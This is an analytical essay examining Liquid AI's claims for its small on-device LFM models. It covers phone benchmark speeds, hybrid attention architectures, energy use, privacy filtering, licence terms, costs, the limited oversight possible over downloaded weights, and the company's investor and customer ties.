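The *LFM2 Technical Report* gives speeds on a Samsung Galaxy S25, with each model compressed to about 4 bits per parameter. Liquid AI ran all the tests in this table, including the quality tests, which are scored as percentages.

| Model | Tokens per second, 1K context | Tokens per second, 4K context | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Training tokens |
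|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B | 69.8 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 74.9 | 58.3 | 11 trillion |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.6 | 37.8 | 46.6 | 52.4 | 35.7 | 9 trillion |
| Gemma-3-1B | 67.5 | 67.1 | 40.1 | 62.9 | 59.6 | 2 trillion |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.7 | 26.9 | 59.1 | 74.0 | 51.4 | 36 trillion |

LFM2-1.2B is 47 per cent faster than Meta's Llama-3.2-1B at the longer context. The comparison is fairly well controlled because Llama has the same number of layers, the same width and the same cache per attention layer, so it is close to the all-attention version in the calculation above. The smaller cache explains only part of the gap. At 4,000 tokens, it reduces the data the phone has to fetch by about 84 megabytes per token, but the phone still has to fetch roughly 600 megabytes of parameters. Much of the rest of the gap probably comes from how quickly a CPU can run short convolutions.

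Google's Gemma-3-1B, a transformer, is 21 per cent faster than LFM2-1.2B at 4,000 tokens. Most of its attention layers attend only to a short window of recent tokens, so their caches stop growing once the window is full. Gemma hardly slows down between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, while LFM2 loses a fifth of its speed. Gemma is also slightly smaller and stores fewer numbers per token in each layer.

LFM2 scores much higher than Gemma on general knowledge and following instructions, and about the same on mathematics. But Google trained Gemma on less than a fifth as many tokens, and more training could raise Gemma's scores without slowing it down.

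IBM makes small Granite models in both transformer and hybrid versions. Liquid AI's *Introducing Pipette*, which announces a benchmarking suite for devices, compares two 350-million-parameter versions on a Galaxy S26 Ultra. As the input grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens, the hybrid kept 78 per cent of its speed and the transformer kept 34 per cent. On the AMD laptop chip in the *LFM2 Technical Report*, however, the transformer was faster even at 4,000 tokens, at 166 tokens per second against the hybrid's 123.

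Many recent phones and laptops have a neural processing unit (NPU), a processor built for AI. *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) found that linear-attention layers slow prefill on NPUs, so hybrids that use them lose their advantage unless engineers reorganise how the software moves data.

For a very small model and a short context, a better architecture can save little more. Cactus, which makes software for running models on phones, measured an LFM with 350 million parameters at 140 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro. The phone's memory could deliver the parameters at most 169 times a second, so even a perfect architecture of the same size and precision could have been only about 20 per cent faster.

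### Does it save energy?

The LFM2 speed tests and Pipette don't measure energy use, even though Hasani talks about it so much. A faster model often uses less energy, but it may not if it draws more power while it runs.

The most useful independent measurements come from Mitra, Karami and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context*. They tested small models on NVIDIA chips for desktops and embedded devices, but did not include any LFMs. With a context of 57,000 tokens, a transformer used 1,492 joules and a state-space model used 370. Below about 8,000 tokens, the transformers were up to 1.9 times faster.

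The pure state-space model's savings came with lower quality. It scored 36 per cent on a general knowledge test where a similar-sized transformer scored 61. But Falcon-H1, a hybrid, read the 57,000-token prompt in 2.95 seconds, compared with 8.24 for the transformer, and scored slightly higher than the transformer on two other tests. So using less attention can save a lot of time on a long document, and probably energy too, without making the model worse.

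Liquid AI's larger models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) compared two models on a Jetson, a small NVIDIA computer. OLMoE, which has 1.3 billion active parameters out of 6.9 billion, needed 2.1 times as much energy per token as Llama-3.2-1B, which uses all of its roughly 1 billion. The paper concludes that energy use follows total parameters, not active ones. That goes too far, since OLMoE has nearly seven times as many total parameters but needed only 2.1 times the energy. Still, active parameters clearly aren't a safe guide to energy use either.

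### LFM2.5 and LFM3

In October 2026 Liquid AI compared its LFM2.5-24B-A2B with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has about 50 per cent more parameters. The LFM model scored higher on two tests of AI agents, LiveClaw (48.1 to 38.2) and AutomationBench (27.7 to 8.7). Qwen scored higher on software engineering (66.2 to 51.0) and graduate-level science (83.7 to 74.4).

These results can't show whether hybrids beat transformers, because Qwen3.6 is also a hybrid. Of its 40 layers, 30 use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, and 10 use ordinary attention with a gate, according to *Architectural Comparison*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

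Training is just as likely an explanation as architecture. LFM2.5-24B-A2B has nearly the same architecture as the LFM2 model it replaced, but Liquid AI nearly doubled the first stage of training for the new model, from 17 to 33 trillion tokens, and then trained it inside the software that agents use. The new model performs best on the kind of work covered in that later training.

Independent scores raise the same difficulty. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026), LFM2.5-2.6B tied for first place among models that fit on a phone. It answered a standard prompt on an iPhone in 8.0 seconds, while the other first-place model took 21.4. Artificial Analysis scored the quality itself and checked Liquid AI's method for measuring speed. But the LFM tied for first only because one component of the score rewards models for declining to answer when they would otherwise make something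 up. Without that component, three other models would have ranked above it. That behavior is valuable, but it more likely comes from training than from short convolutions.

LFM3 moved further towards attention. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (27 October 2026) describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers. Thirteen layers are gated short convolutions, which now span seven tokens instead of three. Five use attention with a window of 256 tokens, and six use attention over the whole context. The company repeated its search on 14 combinations of hardware and software, and sliding windows, which had helped Gemma run faster than LFM2, gave the best trade-off between quality and speed. Allowing for its size, LFM3 is as fast as LFM2-1.2B on short prompts and about 25 per cent faster with 8,000 tokens in context.

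LFM3-1.7B also averages 49.4 across Liquid AI's benchmarks, compared with 31.6 for the larger LFM2.5-2.6B, but the architecture and the training again changed together. To separate their effects, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in their layers, keeping the size, data and training method the same.

### "Scaling laws define architecture"

Scaling laws describe how models improve as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Hasani says that "scaling laws define architecture", meaning that the best design depends on the model's size, so he concedes that transformers are the better choice at the largest scale. Structure built into a model acts as an assumption about the data. A good assumption helps a small model that has seen few examples, but it limits a huge model that could have learned something better.

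The argument is plausible, but Hasani's claim about trillions of parameters is an extrapolation. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Liquid AI's scaling experiments ran from 10 million to 72 billion parameters.

Twelve days after the date on that interview, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 69 linear-attention layers and 24 full-attention layers in K3's published configuration. The linear-attention layers build on Gated DeltaNet, which Hasani had given as an example of the special treatment he said large models don't need.

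Moonshot had already run something close to the controlled comparison that LFM3 lacks. *Kimi Linear*, its report on a smaller model with the same kind of layers, found that the hybrid beat full attention "under fair comparisons", on both short and long contexts. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, though that figure also includes changes to the training data and the experts. Moonshot says K3 still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The makers of those two models don't publish their designs, so outsiders can't tell whether the best models are plain transformers.

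Hasani's best support comes from another Chinese developer, MiniMax (2025), which explained why it returned to full attention for its M2 model after building a hybrid. The hybrid did just as well on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale it showed clear weaknesses in multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to connect several facts to reach an answer. MiniMax also found the software for linear attention immature. It tried sliding windows too, but it did so by converting a model that had already learned to rely on full attention, which is a harder test than training with windows from the start.

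Many readers took this as proof that efficient attention had failed. In *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), tscholak, whose team builds hybrids, objected that MiniMax hadn't said so. MiniMax expected the benefits to emerge as contexts grew longer. VentureBeat reported in *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* that by May 2026 the company was preparing a successor, M3, with sparse attention, which compares each token with only a selection of the earlier ones.

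Long contexts take a lot of memory and time in a data centre as well as on a phone, so it isn't surprising that developers of models for both have reached similar designs. The median share of full-attention layers was about a quarter among seven models from 2026 in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*. The share is also a quarter in LFM3-1.7B, and 26 per cent in Kimi K3, which has more than 1,600 times as many parameters.

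## Privacy, access and what Liquid AI sells

Hasani also argues for local AI on grounds of privacy and access, which have little to do with architecture.

### What stays on the device

Hasani's usual example is a car. He told McKinsey that carmakers can't rely on the cloud for "a critical safety feature", and that if the network fails, "you're going to be in trouble". That is hard to dispute, since a safety feature has to keep working when a car loses its connection in a tunnel. But the example doesn't quite fit what Liquid AI is putting into cars, which is mostly a voice assistant that drivers can safely do without for a few minutes.

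If a laptop summarises an email entirely on the device and no other software passes the text on, no AI company sees it. AMD's account of Hasani's conversation with Papermaster goes further and says that local AI creates "a natural air gap". An air gap normally means that a machine has no outside connection, but the assistant that Hasani described to The Cognitive Revolution in July 2026 has an outside connection.

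Labenz, the interviewer, keeps five years of emails, messages and transcripts in a database. Claude can search it from his desktop, but sends all the results to the cloud to work out which ones matter. Labenz wanted a local model to go through them first. Hasani recommended a local "orchestrator", a model that decides where each task should go, along with small models that filter out personal information before anything reaches the cloud.

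Suppose someone asks this assistant to help them contest being fired. The orchestrator searches their email and picks ten relevant messages from two hundred. If they only want to know when the dismissal letter arrived, the orchestrator can answer by itself, and nothing leaves the laptop. If they want a legal argument, the task is probably too hard for it, so the filter removes names, addresses and account numbers from the ten messages before a cloud model reads them.

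Even if the filter removed nothing, the cloud model would see ten messages instead of two hundred, which is a gain in privacy. Any further gain depends on how often the filter misses personal details, and Hasani didn't give that rate. Suppose it catches 99 per cent of them and the ten messages contain 50. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one detail gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent.

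A perfect filter for names wouldn't be enough either, because a phrase like "the only anaesthetist at the hospital" identifies somebody without naming them. A stricter filter could remove that phrase too, but the legal argument may depend on it. The orchestrator, the same small model for which the legal question was too hard, also has to detect when a request is too sensitive to send at all.

### Liquid Context and the private cloud

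Liquid AI's newest product, Liquid Context, raises the same problem. *Liquid AI puts a personal context layer for agents on Snapdragon* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the software learns a user's routines and preferences from activity on the device, with the user's permission, and passes the relevant parts to AI agents the user has chosen. These agents can come from other companies and can run in the cloud.

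Liquid AI says that the personal context stays on the device and that agents get only what the user allows. But any context that a cloud agent receives has left the device. Liquid AI (2026) is more careful in the German version of its press release, which says that the software builds and maintains the context locally. In one of the company's examples, an agent rearranges the day's meetings after a message arrives saying that the user's child is sick. If that agent runs in the cloud, its provider may well learn about the child.

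The context is also meant to move between the user's devices. 안 (2026), in the Korean news report *다음 물결은 로컬AI*, explains that a car or PC could use context already gathered on a phone. This is convenient, but it puts a detailed record of someone's habits on several machines. Keeping the record out of a data centre doesn't protect it from a thief, malware or a jealous partner who knows the passcode.

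Apple and Google instead send tasks that are too hard for a phone to cloud servers designed so that even company staff can't see the data. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and Google followed with Private AI Compute in 2025. In both, the device encrypts a request so that only servers it has verified can read it. Apple also publishes the server software for outside researchers to inspect.

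With this approach, a large model can read the dismissal emails in full. The user has to trust the design of the servers instead of the accuracy of a filter, and still needs a connection. This looks like the better option for hard tasks with private data, because a filter protects people by removing information the model may need. Wanting privacy therefore isn't always a reason to choose a small model.

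### Who can afford it

Hasani thinks efficiency will let AI reach everyone. SiliconANGLE's *Liquid AI debuts extremely small, high-performance foundation models for on device* (2025), on the launch of a set of small specialised models called Nanos, quotes him as saying "we ship intelligence to the device", at a cost that "finally scales to everyone". A year later, 안 reported that he wanted LFMs on half of the world's devices by 2029. He said manufacturers make more than two billion processors a year that could run such models.

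Liquid AI's smallest Nano models make on-device AI believable for simple jobs. A model with 350 million parameters takes up about 175 megabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on almost any smartphone. But each Nano does one kind of job, such as translating between Japanese and English or extracting data from invoices.

A general assistant needs much more memory. The 24-billion-parameter model that Labenz asked about needs 12 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, more than most phones have available. *Qualcomm's NPU Upgrade Unlocks Massive 30B Parameter AI Models For Next-Gen Phones* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Qualcomm's next AI processor for phones will support mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion parameters. A model that size takes up 15 gigabytes at the same precision, so the phone will need a lot of memory as well as the new chip. When Liquid AI released an improved 24-billion-parameter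 model in October 2026, it advertised 184 tokens a second on Apple's M5 Max, a chip for expensive laptops.

Fine-tuning the model would add to the hardware cost, and Hasani priced it at tens of dollars to the low thousands. He told Labenz that the user's own computer could do the training, and that the system could generate its own practice examples, so it wouldn't need to see the private data. Liquid AI was building a platform to automate the process. The October model may need less tuning, but Hasani's estimate is still useful for comparing the cost of local and cloud AI.

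A hundred dollars, near the bottom of his range, buys 2.5 million tokens of output from Claude Fable 5.2, or 5,000 responses of 500 tokens each. The same amount buys about 140 million tokens from Liquid AI's 24-billion-parameter model in the cloud, at the prices in the company's *Build with Liquid*. Someone with a cheap phone and a decent connection is therefore better off using the cloud. Local models are more useful to people with poor connections, and to organisations that can tune a model once and give it to thousands of users.

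Liquid AI's *LFM License* also limits free commercial use of the models to companies with annual revenue below $10 million. According to a guide Liquid AI updated on 15 October 2026, the limit applies to the whole corporate group, so a small subsidiary of a large company has to pay. If a start-up builds an LFM into its product, any business customer above the limit needs its own licence.

Liquid AI's sales page says that research, education and non-profit use is "always free", which is slightly broader than what the licence allows. The licence exempts only qualifying non-profits, and only for research or non-commercial purposes. According to the guide, a for-profit school using the models commercially must respect the limit. The rule may also cover text that the models generate. In Hugging Face's *Does the "Threshold" in the license also apply to finetuning*, an intern at a large company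 asked about training examples generated with an LFM, and someone replied that the employer would need to comply if the intern had made them as part of the job.

These terms are generous for hobbyists and small firms. But OpenAI released GPT-OSS under the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which has no revenue limit, so Liquid AI's models are not the most accessible.

### Control without oversight

A cloud provider can change a model, raise its price or withdraw it. Labenz said in July that he planned to use Anthropic's Fable "whenever I get it back". Someone who has downloaded an LFM doesn't have this problem. The licence grants "perpetual" and "irrevocable" rights, which end only if the user breaks the terms or exceeds the revenue limit. By contrast, the 2025 terms for Liquid AI's own developer platform grant a "revocable" licence.

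The same permanence makes it hard for Liquid AI to deal with problems. It can't see how people use downloaded weights, and it can't repair or recall them. Users who break the licence must delete their copies, but Liquid AI can't act until it learns of the breach. The licence is also much stricter about revenue than about behaviour. Its guide says that people below the revenue limit may use the models "for any purpose", and the licence provides the models "as is", with users responsible for the risks.

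Outsiders can only partly make up for this. The European Open Source AI Index's *LFM2* entry lists the weights Liquid AI published for LFM2-24B-A2B, but no training data or training code. Anyone can therefore test how the model behaves, but can't check what it was trained on.

Faults matter more when a model acts on its answers. In a comment on Hugging Face's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B*, a user reported that LFM2.5-2.6B made something up during an agent task, apparently after a tool returned badly formatted data. Google's Gemma 4 E4B completed a similar task without the error. The user suspected that a clearer prompt might have prevented the fault, and one report isn't enough to show how often it happens. But a cloud provider could fix such a fault for all its users, whereas people with downloaded copies have to notice the problem and install a new version.

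For today's small models, the user's control seems worth this loss of oversight. A model that reads invoices can't do much harm, and anyone who wants help with something dangerous can download a more capable one. According to 안's report, Hasani wants an era of on-device agents that improve themselves, and that could change the balance. Once an agent has retrained itself on its owner's data, it is no longer the model Liquid AI tested, and perhaps nobody else is testing it.

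Device makers could keep some oversight by updating the models they install, as they already do with other software. But users would then lose some of the control that makes local AI attractive. Hasani doesn't seem very worried about this. When Labenz asked whether models would come tied to the hardware, he replied, "why do you want to change the model?" He added that manufacturers should also support other open models.

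### From argument to product

Hasani's arguments closely match what Liquid AI sells.

| Hasani's argument | Liquid AI's product | Intended buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should run AI on their own hardware | Licences for open-weight models | Companies with revenue of $10 million or more |
| Small specialised models can do the work of large ones | Custom models | Large companies such as Shopify and Mercedes-Benz |
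| Devices need an "intelligence layer" | Models designed for particular chips, Liquid Context and Liquid Agent | Chip and device makers |
| Simple jobs don't need a frontier model | A cloud API, priced per token | Software developers |

The free models work partly as advertising. According to The Cognitive Revolution's notes, people download LFMs from Hugging Face more than a million times a week. Most of those downloads probably earn Liquid AI nothing directly, but a company that builds a successful product on a free model will eventually have to buy a licence.

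Of Liquid AI's products, the cloud API fits Hasani's public image least well. The company sells access to its models by the token, directly and through the marketplaces OpenRouter and Vercel. This is consistent with his belief in a mixture of local and cloud AI, but a request to the API leaves the device just as a request to ChatGPT does. Like any other model, an LFM protects privacy only when it runs locally.

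The "intelligence layer" is both a prediction and a sales pitch. Hasani told Labenz that chip makers should follow the example of NVIDIA, whose Nemotron models help it sell chips. He thinks a company with slightly weaker hardware could still win if that hardware came with an efficient model. Few chip makers have NVIDIA's experience building models, so many that took this advice would need a partner like Liquid AI. Liquid AI already works with AMD and Qualcomm, and device makers can license its Liquid Agent, which runs on the 2.6-billion-parameter model.

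### Investors, customers and allies

Some of Liquid AI's best-known supporters have also invested in it. Latham & Watkins (2023), the law firm that advised the company, reports a $37.5 million seed round at a $303 million valuation, with investors including Samsung's venture arm and Shopify co-founder Tobias Lütke. A year later, SiliconANGLE's *Liquid AI raises $250M led by AMD* (2024) reported the next round and put total seed funding at $46.6 million, which presumably includes an earlier investment. McKay's *AMD Leads $250M Investment in Liquid AI, Betting on Worm-Inspired AI Architecture* gives the new valuation as $2.3 billion, more than seven times the old one.

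AMD has both invested in Liquid AI and promoted its ideas. When the Nanos came out, Papermaster, AMD's technology chief, called them "a powerful inflection point for AI PCs". AMD sells processors for those PCs. The article AMD published about his conversation with Hasani in April 2026 doesn't mention that AMD had led the funding round, so readers could easily take it for agreement between two independent experts.

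AMD also sells chips for data centres, so it can profit whether AI runs there or on devices. Liquid AI has more at stake, although it too earns money from the cloud. These interests help explain why Hasani talks so much more about the hundreds of billions of dollars people spend on phones than about the efficiency of a busy data centre. They don't make his claims false, and Anthropic and OpenAI have at least as much to gain from persuading people that they need large models.

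A customer's decision to pay for a model is better evidence of its quality than an investor's praise, because a bad model would damage the customer's own product. But some of Liquid AI's customers have also invested in the company, so they are not independent. Hasani told McKinsey that clients and their strategic investors funded its first round, and Liquid AI says that its customer Shopify took part in the round AMD led.

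Shopify has the most convincing results so far. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that Shopify's first Liquid model went live on 13 November 2025, handling searches in merchants' online shops in under 20 milliseconds. Mikhail Parakhin, Shopify's chief technology officer, said in the announcement, "No one else is delivering sub‑20ms inference on real workloads like this." He added that in some uses a Liquid model with about half as many parameters beat Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma while running two to ten times faster.

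Shopify, the customer, has confirmed the models' speed, and their quality for some tasks that it didn't describe in detail. According to the announcement, a recommendation system the two companies built together also led to more purchases in controlled tests, but no figures are given. According to Summify's machine-made summary of a later Latent Space podcast interview with Parakhin, Shopify uses Liquid models to categorise products, and he doesn't put them on a level with top models such as GPT-5.4. This work supports Hasani's case for small, fast models, but it isn't an example of on-device AI, because Shopify runs it on its own platform, not on shoppers' phones.

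Liquid AI's multi-year partnership with Mercedes-Benz is the better test of that. Mercedes-Benz announced it on 23 April 2026 in *Next Generation in-car intelligence*, and it covers recent car models in North America. The company says Liquid AI's models will process speech inside the car without depending on the cloud, and will complement the cloud models it already uses. It aims to have them in the first production cars in the second half of 2026.

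Hasani told Labenz that the Mercedes model takes up only 600 megabytes and matches the best audio models. Both claims are his own. Mercedes-Benz confirmed the partnership and the plan, but its announcement didn't give the model's size or any test results. The size is plausible for a voice assistant, since 600 megabytes can hold about 1.2 billion parameters at 4 bits each.
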